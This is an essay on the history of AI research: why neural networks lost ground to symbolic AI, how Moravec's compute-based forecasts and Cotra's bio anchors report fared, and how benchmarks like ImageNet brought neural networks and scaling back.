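Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at ONR, told Olazaran that in the 1960s his office had funds of about 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated its funding on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, which also had the best computers. Rosen's group had no digital computer for its experiments until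 June 1964, more than four years after the group began.

Accounts of Rosenblatt's funding don't quite agree. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted large sums. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said in a memorial tribute that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from various agencies, and had lost it because of a law that required military research money to serve a military need. Both men were speaking from memory, but Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to get more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

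Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells the connectionists' account of the rivalry as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one working with computer programs and the other with neural networks, get along until "Lord DARPA" arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom. The first sister then sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the other. Papert thinks this is unfair to their book, *Perceptrons*, because he says more than half of it reports surprising things that perceptrons can do. But he admits to "some hostility", and says that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use.

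Papert had little to gain from that admission, so it is good evidence that competition for money helped to motivate the book, but it does not show that the book affected who got funding. Papert was also writing after neural networks had become popular again, when he had reason to play down how strongly he had meant to condemn them. Minsky told Olazaran that the story about DARPA was "just a myth" and that the neural network researchers had run out of good ideas.

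### Which explanation fits the record?

There are four plausible explanations for the displacement: neural networks had no workable next step, symbolic AI had more projects small enough for a student to finish, defence money went to a few symbolic centres, or the critics won the argument. They are hard to separate because all four would have favoured symbolic AI in the mid-1960s.

The book was not the original cause, but the critics' arguments are harder to rule out. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published several of his objections in 1961. He also consulted for SRI before the group there changed direction. Olazaran concludes from his interviews that these arguments had a real effect before 1969. Still, Rosenblatt had listed most of the same difficulties himself, and Widrow and the SRI researchers cited their own failure to train a second layer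 when they explained why they left.

Widrow's case is the best evidence that the lack of a next step mattered independently of other factors. He did not join the symbolic camp, and he didn't need ARPA's approval to work on antennas. He moved a learning rule he already had from a problem where it had stalled to problems where it worked. This looks very much like the mechanism in the effort claim, that fields put less work into views without near-term projects.

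The best evidence about the supply of student projects comes from Minsky. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, he said that he and Papert had spent a year too long on *Perceptrons* and proved all the easy conjectures: "We didn't leave anything for students to do." He thought this was why ten years passed without another significant paper on the subject. Meanwhile, his students at MIT were writing theses on symbolic problem-solving. Symbolic researchers had also made their field easier to work in by postponing a hard problem. Minsky wrote in 1968 that they had agreed to set aside how a machine acquires knowledge until they better understood how to represent and use it.

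But neural networks had offered student projects too. At least four of Widrow's doctoral students worked on learning rules and storage capacity in the early 1960s. Those projects ran out once researchers had worked through single-layer networks and could not extend the work to a second layer, so this explanation partly reduces to the first. Rosenblatt's temperament may have made the shortage worse. O'Brien recalled that Rosenblatt never picked small problems that might produce results in a year or two, and usually chose ones unlikely to be solved within ten or twenty. Olazaran doesn't provide a yearly count of theses in each camp, which would show whether the supply of student work changed before or after the senior researchers left.

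The evidence that funding explains the shift comes partly from comparing countries. In the 1970s neural network research declined less in Europe than in the United States, and it also continued in Japan. When the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British AI in 1973, he treated computer-based study of the nervous system as one of its three main areas, alongside robotics and a category that covered symbolic AI. Researchers in these countries had no better way to train networks with several layers than the Americans had, so the lack of a training method can't explain the difference, but ARPA's concentration of money might. The comparison is imperfect because much of the European work had moved towards neuroscience and psychology, where a network could be interesting as a model of the brain even if it did nothing useful. That gave researchers workable projects even without a better training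 method.

Rosenblatt wanted to build his next project, and money was certainly an obstacle, but the project might not have led anywhere even with funding. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at ONR and thought well of him, said that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

Olazaran is reluctant to say that technical problems decided the outcome. He belongs to a school of sociology that treats a winning theory's apparent superiority as a result of the controversy ending, never as the cause. This makes him alert to how much Minsky and Papert's readers inferred from theorems about single-layer networks, but it also commits him in advance to the view that technical problems were not decisive. In his interviews, people who believed in neural networks and had every reason to keep working on them say they were stuck, which suggests that the technical failure mattered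 more than his theory allows.

### Back-propagation as a test

If the lack of a training method was the obstacle, researchers should have returned to neural networks when someone found one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a rule for training networks with several layers, and researchers were soon applying it to many different problems. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently developed similar methods at about the same time.

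Back-propagation replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. After the network produces an answer, back-propagation calculates the error at each output and sends these errors back along the connections, multiplying each by the weight of the connection it travels along. Each intermediate unit adds up the errors that reach it and scales the sum by the steepness of its own curve. The result shows how much the unit contributed to the error and which way to adjust its incoming weights.

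In the exclusive-or network above, suppose both inputs are on and the output is too high. The middle unit's connection to the output has a negative weight, so making the middle unit more active lowers the output. The rule therefore raises the weights leading into the middle unit, which suppresses the output more strongly the next time. Rumelhart's group taught a network exclusive-or this way, and according to Papert it took 2,232 training examples.

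Papert argued that the new experiments were all "toy" problems and that nobody had shown the method would keep working on large ones. Later networks did work on large problems, but his complaint was a fair description of the evidence in the mid-1980s. Many researchers took up back-propagation based on toy problems, before any decisive result, which suggests that a lack of projects had been holding the field back.

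The method had been available for more than a decade. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, developed an essentially equivalent technique in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky said it was not promising. His thesis committee then decided that a paper on training multilayer perceptrons was not enough for a doctorate. Werbos applied the technique to political forecasting instead and got his degree in 1974. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to a mathematician at MIT, who also turned him down.

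This is mostly Werbos's own account, and he felt he had been denied credit. But Minsky brought up the episode unprompted, although Olazaran had to supply the name. Minsky remembered thinking the idea impractical, because it learned slowly and might settle on a poor solution when a better one existed.

So the missing method alone cannot explain what happened in the 1970s. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain it either, at least for small demonstrations, since Papert says that those of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Whether useful networks needed far more computing power is a separate question. By then the critics' arguments probably did matter, because a student with a possible solution had to convince people who believed the problem was not worth solving. Werbos also had no group of colleagues to try out his method, improve it and publish results that others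 could build on. He was like the lone chemist in Kitcher's model, who gains nothing by switching to a method that needs many workers.

By 1986 a community was ready to use back-propagation. Hinton and the psychologist James Anderson had organised a meeting in 1979 for scattered researchers who were doing similar work without knowing it, and Rumelhart and others had formed a regular group in San Diego in 1981. People had therefore begun returning to neural networks some years earlier. Computers had also become cheaper, and symbolic AI was struggling with tasks such as speech recognition. The revival shows that a workable method can attract many researchers quickly once a community is ready to use it. It doesn't show whether the method would have been enough without that community, though what happened to Werbos suggests that it would not.

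### Did researchers stop believing in neural networks?

Citations give a rough measure of how influence shifted between the two camps. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched the Web of Science for publications using each approach's vocabulary and found 106,278 connectionist and 65,522 symbolic ones. They then plotted the ratio of cited publications from the two sets over time. They agree with Olazaran that the symbolic camp long treated neural networks with contempt. They also mapped the hundred most cited authors in papers that mention "artificial intelligence", who fell into two distinct clusters, which suggests that the camps remained separate communities.

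The totals are of little use for judging the 1960s, because they run to 2018 and include terms such as "deep learning". "Perceptron" is the only connectionist search term that names a machine of that period, so the search could easily miss a paper by Widrow's group or SRI. Citations also can't show whether researchers who left neural networks had stopped believing in them.

At least one researcher stopped pursuing neural networks without rejecting them. Nils Nilsson, a leading member of the SRI group who became prominent in symbolic AI, told Olazaran that when the group changed direction he still thought neural networks "would have some use at some future time". If everyone had been like him, the claim that fields lose confidence in views without tractable near-term projects, as well as stop pursuing them, would be false in this case.

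Many researchers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, although its theorems covered only one layer. In an article for *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran argues that this "official" reading helped to make symbolic AI look legitimate, and that AI researchers rewrote the history after neural networks revived. In a 1976 paper, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligent activity might work as evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. Neural networks had been such a hypothesis fifteen years earlier, and Newell and Simon could cite this absence because few people in American AI were still working on them.

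## Were early forecasts based on computing power ignored because they offered nothing to do?

Papert thought the computers of 1970 were enough for small neural networks. But in May 1976 Hans Moravec, who was working at Stanford on a vehicle that steered itself by camera, argued that AI of every kind needed about a million times more computing power than it had. If he was right, a researcher with an ordinary computer and a three-year grant could do little except wait.

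Moravec thought his colleagues avoided the subject of computing power partly because they could do nothing about it. His account is unusually direct testimony for the suspicion that fields lose correct views that offer no workable projects.

### A million times too slow

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) began by estimating how much computing human vision does. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as an image of a million points, refreshed ten times a second. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. If the whole thickness does as much processing, layer for layer, each image goes through a thousand operations. Human vision would then perform 10,000 operations a second, each on a full million-point image.

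The standard AI computer of the time was the PDP-10. Scaling up from a smaller picture, Moravec estimated that the PDP-10 would need at least 160 seconds for one such operation, even with carefully hand-written code. Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a gap of 1.6 million. He then cut the gap to about 100,000 to allow for programs that skip the unimportant parts of a picture.

Moravec also estimated that the whole brain's 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, can generate 40 trillion bits of change a second, compared with about 8.5 million for a PDP-10. He called this a factor of about a million, but the ratio is nearly five million.

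The numbers are rough, as Moravec said himself. A program in interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s to match human vision. But far fewer would be enough if someone took the machines apart and rewired their components for this one job. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revised version of the essay, added "perhaps only one!" So part of the gap came from using general-purpose machines for a specialised job.

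The shortage also limited his own research. His vehicle's program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. Some promising ideas, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, required almost no new programming, but he couldn't reasonably try many of them because a run would have taken days or weeks.

According to Moravec, people in the early days of AI had worried openly that their machines were too small, but the field had since avoided the subject. He blamed this on wishful thinking, "a feeling that there was nothing to be done about it anyway", and fear that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and cost it funding. In the 1976 version, he also blamed "scientific snobbery", saying that many of the field's most influential figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and looked down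 on the idea that it was a matter of engineering and scale.

Moravec's testimony is valuable because he was a participant, but he named nobody and cited no grant that anyone had lost. He also had a stake in the argument, since he wanted bigger computers.

### The reply in McCarthy's files

At least one important reader did not ignore the essay. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, kept a file called *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). It is dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. The file is unsigned but carries his initials, so he almost certainly wrote the comments.

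McCarthy doubted Moravec's conclusions. He thought current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers might achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase.

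He was harsher about Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which he called "simply false". He also proposed a test. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision, only very slowly. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

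This is a good objection. Nobody could give the demonstration, because nobody knew which thousand operations to run. But the objection doesn't refute a weaker claim, that researchers needed fast machines to find out which operations to run. At 44 hours a picture, someone with sole use of a PDP-10 could process about 200 pictures a year, so a program that had to learn from a million pictures would need about 5,000 years. Moravec made a similar point when he complained that slow runs limited his experiments, but he undermined it by insisting that the solutions were already known. The 1978 version softens a remark about human intelligence that McCarthy had disputed, but repeats the sentence about brute force unchanged.

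So McCarthy had read the argument, considered the numbers and rejected the conclusion for reasons unrelated to a lack of projects. His objections were reasonable, although he ran a laboratory and had reasons not to tell funders that his computers were a million times too slow. But one reader can't represent a whole field.

### The machine Moravec wanted to build

Moravec did propose a project. Much of the 1976 essay is a design for a large parallel computer, in which many small processors work at the same time and send each other messages. The hard part was letting any processor reach any other without congestion. Moravec adapted the engineer K. E. Batcher's design for sorting numbers to sort messages by destination. The network hardware per processor grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so going from a thousand processors to a million would only quadruple it.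 He also sketched versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol for the machine, and urged people to build one of moderate size because simulating it on an ordinary computer would be "next to useless".

He priced a small computer, somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, at about $1,000 in large quantities. A thousand of them would cost a million dollars, and the network connecting them would at most double that. A new PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps have afforded the thousand-computer system, but a student working on computer vision could not have built it for a thesis.

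Even then, the machine would not have tested the view that inspired it. A thousand processors would still have been about a hundred times too weak to match human vision on Moravec's lower estimate, and a thousand times too weak to match the whole brain. If the results had been disappointing, Moravec could still have said that the machine was too small. The project was workable, but it couldn't settle the argument with McCarthy in the 1970s.

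### Thirty years at one MIPS

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) based its estimate of the brain's computing power on a better yardstick, robot vision programs that did roughly what the retina does. The programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

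Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS. This was a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction and could equally have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

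Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that speed, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for more valuable work. In the meantime, he wrote in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable".

AI researchers had already waited decades for more computing power. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS available from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book, attributes this to the field buying cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Military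 funding had declined after the Vietnam War, and more research groups shared what was left. Once a personal computer offered 1 MIPS for $1,000, researchers no longer needed cheaper machines, and the power available to their programs rose to about 500 MIPS by 1998.

Computer chess escaped the freeze because IBM, Cray and other companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years chess programs went from very weak play to beating the world champion, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. This doesn't show that the rest of AI would have done as well with the same hardware, because chess programmers already had a search method that could use the extra speed. McCarthy thought other parts of AI lacked such a method.

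In the 1970s, Moravec accused his colleagues of keeping quiet about the shortage of computing power. Twenty years later, he mainly blamed a lack of money, writing that the freeze came about "mainly from necessity, but partly from habit" and from a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

### How good were the forecasts?

Moravec's estimate of the power needed rose about tenfold each decade.

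| Date of forecast | Power needed to match a brain | When it would be available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 and 1978 | About 1 million MIPS (a million PDP-10s) | For about $1 million within ten years | Wrong |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Supercomputers got there in about 2008 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | In cheap computers in the 2020s | Prices were close to his trend in 2015 |

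Moravec's first forecast failed badly. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of a thousand in ten years, although it had been falling by a factor of ten every five years. On the growth rates he gave later, it fell by a factor of about 64. Even if he had been right about prices, the machine he forecast would have had only a hundredth of the power he later thought necessary. In 1978 he had also supposed that software would keep pace and that machines able to think as well as people might begin to appear in ten years.

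Readers disagree about what Moravec predicted in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has a fictional Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this is probably a misreading, because the book gives a date before 2010 only for the hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, pointed to a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The critics seem to be right, since that heading is Moravec's own wording.

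The 1998 forecast holds up best. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the human brain cost only about $3 an hour. If that estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she noted, "we would already be in the robot revolution". By 2009 Moravec had become more cautious and thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

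Yet AI systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems did arrive in the 2020s. One reason they didn't arrive as soon as the hardware was cheap enough is that Moravec's 100 million MIPS was an estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind, and training takes far more computation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, which would take a 100-million-MIPS computer roughly 30 years. Moravec had foreseen this too, at least in outline. He expected factories to train robot programs on machines a thousand times more powerful and then copy the results. A machine of that size would finish GPT-3's training in about twelve days.

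### Can anyone forecast AI from the size of a brain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, thinks forecasting AI from computing power is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how fast their knowledge of intelligence and algorithms grows, and how much power a given state of knowledge requires. Only computing power can be graphed reliably. Someone who knows almost nothing about the other two can't work out a date, even with a precise forecast of computer prices.

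In his view, the brain can't fill the gap because it shows only that one design works with a certain amount of computation. A builder might need much less or far more, depending on how well they understood intelligence. McCarthy made a similar argument in 1976. Moravec's own estimates also support this view, since the amount of computation he thought necessary changed by a factor of a hundred in about twenty years.

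The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that compute still deserves the most attention, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. According to Christiano's figures for chess, modern algorithms would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than a thousand. Hardware mattered more by that measure. But he added that old programs could not reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of computing power, which suggests that algorithms mattered more. Moravec and McCarthy were each right about part of this, and which part matters more depends on how far ahead one looks.

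Yudkowsky's main target was *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report tried to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth to about 20 or 30 per cent a year. Unlike Moravec, Cotra estimated the computation needed for training. She used several "biological anchors", including the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime and the computation all animals performed during evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she gave these anchors 90 per cent of her confidence and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress (getting the same result from less computation). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10 per cent chance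 of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

By 2026 those dates looked late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander used a comparison of the report's inputs with later data to explain its errors. Cotra had expected "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently people use it, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

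She was nearly right about spending and hardware prices. Her main error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought that large groups of researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, progress on that task had been slow because it was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

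Cotra had written that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress of all the main parts of her model. Only one study gave her the kind of measurement she wanted, so she relied on it. This resembles the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easy to look, though she was open about where her evidence was thin.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects the idea that one bad number spoiled a good model. It argues that averaging several anchors helps only if each is connected to the answer, and that a calculation dominated by the nervous systems of ancient nematode worms is not. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This defends the estimate, but it also means that most of the anchors added nothing useful.

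In the same essay, Alexander says that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but the closest he came to giving a date was offering even odds on 2030, which Alexander says he did "not totally seriously". It is too early to judge Cotra's median. Alexander compares it with what other forecasters now expect for human-level AI, which is an easier standard than 20 per cent growth. The growth rates in her model can already be checked, and they were too low.

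### Doubt, or nothing to do?

Cotra's report got a great deal of attention. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, and dozens of later posts discussed or adapted it. It also gave readers things to do, such as changing its inputs, measuring algorithmic progress or replacing its anchors, and several did them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, describes a model that keeps the idea of a compute threshold but sets that threshold using the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

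Moravec's essay offered readers much less of this, so the contrast fits the idea that views get more attention when they offer projects. But Cotra also had a rich funder that wanted an answer. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) introduces her work by saying that anyone who hopes to shape powerful AI needs to know when it might appear. She also wrote when large models were producing striking results. Either could explain the difference in reception, even if the supply of projects had no effect.

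Social pressure may also have mattered. In the comments on Alexander's review, one reader suggested that Cotra started with a respectable-sounding date and would have adjusted other inputs to keep it. Alexander replied that looking into the report had made him doubt this, because she had so little evidence on algorithmic progress to choose from. The reader answered that her 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040, had changed several other things, so she must have had some freedom. They didn't settle the question. If the reader was right, social pressure influenced a forecast that offered plenty of projects.

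The evidence that people disbelieved Moravec's forecast is better than the evidence that they neglected it. McCarthy's objections are on record, and they explain why a sensible person would have doubted the forecast even if it had offered plenty of research projects. Readers in 1976 also saw the ten-year prediction, which was wrong. The essay is easier to admire now, and *Reflections on 2025* (2025), by the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie, credits Moravec with a "Compute Theory of Everything" that the field took decades to accept. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprints the passage and objects that compute is necessary but not sufficient, which was roughly McCarthy's position fifty years earlier.

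A lack of workable projects explains what people did better than what they believed. Moravec could not run experiments he was almost certain would help, and few laboratories could afford the computing power to run them. AI programs started using more power as soon as it became cheap, before anything had proved him right. This doesn't show that researchers accepted his argument, because they would have bought faster computers in the 1990s whatever they thought of it.

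Waiting for those computers did the field little harm, since the electronics industry was going to build them anyway. Choosing the wrong methods may have done more. Anyone who believed Moravec in 1978 had a reason to work on programs that would improve as computers got faster, advice that the computer scientist Richard Sutton later made famous. But Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best results came from programs finely crafted by hand, and that learning programs overtook them at around 100 MIPS. A student who chose learning programs in 1978 because they would eventually do better would probably have had worse results for the next fifteen years.

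## What brought neural networks and scaling back?

Back-propagation revived interest in neural networks in 1986, but the interest faded. Networks needed a lot of tuning, training often ended in poor solutions, and they ran slowly on ordinary processors. By the early 2000s many machine learning researchers preferred methods with firmer mathematical guarantees, such as support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin on either side. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest, and within two years networks were the dominant method in computer vision. By 2020 one company was spending millions of dollars to train a single large network.

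By the time neural networks returned, hardware, the supply of data, and the way the field decided who was right had changed a great deal, though the networks themselves had changed surprisingly little.

### A score that funders could read

In the early 1980s DARPA's managers often couldn't tell whether the AI research they paid for was making progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote a history of one programme whose managers judged projects by the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. The grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another.

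Koch and Peterson draw on archives, 45 interviews and 90,000 papers. They trace the change to 1985, when Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test them on recordings the systems had never processed. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

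The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built from hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Such models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based one easily.

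So a common score let researchers show that an unpopular method worked, even to people who disliked it, without anyone having to agree on what intelligence was. But BBN already had a working system to enter, and a contest doesn't help a view whose holders have nothing to submit.

A benchmark score also supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), if the test examples are independent of the model, drawn at random from one source and numerous enough, the score estimates how well the model will do on further examples from that source. Concluding that one method is better in general requires further assumptions.

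The amount of training data is especially important when comparing methods. Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that one method can perform better with little data and another with a lot. For example, if method A starts with an error rate of 20 per cent and cuts it by a tenth whenever its data grows tenfold, while method B starts at 40 per cent and cuts it by three-tenths, B has the lower error rate after three tenfold increases.

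| Training examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A's error | 20% | 18% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| Method B's error | 40% | 28% | 19.6% | 13.7% |

If the standard benchmark has 20,000 examples, A wins every year. B's supporters can say their method will win one day, but they can't show it, and they will have trouble publishing. Neural network researchers were in roughly this position in the early 2000s, when the main machine learning conferences were starting to require state-of-the-art scores for acceptance.

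### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet gave neural networks a much larger benchmark. Its builders paid people online to label photographs, and the 2010 contest used about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes. Its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 classes that year. Some researchers had doubted the point of collecting images of thousands of kinds of object when programs couldn't yet recognise one reliably.

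Each program could offer five labels for an image, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. Nobody entered a deep neural network (one with many layers) in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The gap is too large to be luck, since even with only 10,000 test images chance would usually move AlexNet's score by less than one point. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

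AlexNet's design was similar to a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. According to Koch and Peterson, LeCun's network had about 10,000 adjustable weights and AlexNet had 60 million. Krizhevsky trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards, made for video games, that listed for about $500 each. The independent writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), puts the cost of the whole computer at perhaps $1,500. A graduate student could therefore do the experiment, unlike any that Moravec wanted to try in 1976.

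But Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last of them ten days before the ImageNet result. The field took much less notice of those wins. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet mattered more partly because of its size, and because it changed what researchers regarded as progress. The Toronto group that created AlexNet wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Moravec had also told people to wait for hardware, but the Toronto group already had the best score in the world, and anyone who bought the next generation of GPUs could expect a better one.

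Graphics cards made neural network research practical years before most researchers returned to it, which suggests that a lack of projects was not the only thing holding it back. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had shown by 2009 that the cards greatly speed up training, but publications on deep learning did not shoot up until 2013, after the decisive result. Most of the field was waiting for evidence, which was reasonable. Producing that evidence required the cards, the dataset, and the few people who had kept working on networks.

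### How the field narrowed

Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while Koch and Peterson find that the number of papers on rival methods stayed about level. The rivals' share of papers therefore fell without researchers having to abandon them. For example, if researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on other methods while deep learning grows from 500 papers to 9,000, the other methods' share falls from two-thirds to a tenth.

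Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for part of this. When a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current record-holder. Technology companies had a similar reason to prefer larger networks. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

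The complaint persists. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) says reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so simple ideas may never be developed unless someone attaches them to an expensive experiment. He argues for a change in reviewing and doesn't measure how many ideas the field loses this way.

It is harder to say whether the narrowing was a mistake. At a conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because so little theory explained why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking with inferior methods because you can prove theorems about them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks could say the same about people who work only where there is a leaderboard. Koch and Peterson don't think anyone can settle whether such a narrow field learns more than a varied one would have, but they concede that the narrow one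 brought AI closer to its original goal.

### What happened to people who kept to their topics

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers through the change. These researchers had all published at least once between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. Bao, Lu and Li tracked their papers there until 2022 to see whether those who stuck to their earlier work did better or worse than those who moved away from it.

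Software measured each researcher's persistence by scoring, from 0 to 100, how similar the titles and abstracts of each year's papers were to those of their earlier papers. A paper's impact was its citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year, also from 0 to 100. The analysis compared researchers with themselves in other years, adjusting for their recent record and their collaborators.

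Researchers who persisted with their earlier work tended to publish more papers, both before and after deep learning arrived, but after 2013 they also tended to receive fewer citations. An extra 10 points of similarity was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a drop of 1.8 places in the citation ranking, so a researcher whose papers would have ranked 50th out of 100 ranked about 52nd. This small penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 places by 2022. The researchers who had published the most changed their work the least.

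A hiring committee that counted papers would have preferred the researchers who stayed put for the entire decade. One that looked at citations would have noticed nothing until about 2016, by which time deep learning had been winning contests for years.

The result is less solid than the title suggests. A topic's popularity explains about a fifth of the penalty, and Bao and colleagues say they can't fully separate better work from work the conferences had come to prefer. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent ones still published about 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only one place lower, which could easily be chance. Persistence also isn't the same as sticking with old methods, since someone who worked on neural networks in 2010 and carried on would score as highly persistent.

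The records offer some evidence on whether the field changed because people left or because they switched. The number of these researchers in the yearly data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left tended to be junior and to have published little, and their persistence before 2013 did not predict whether they left. So there is no sign that the conferences drove people out for sticking to their topics. But the study excludes everyone who first published there after 2012, and these newcomers may have caused most of the change in the field.

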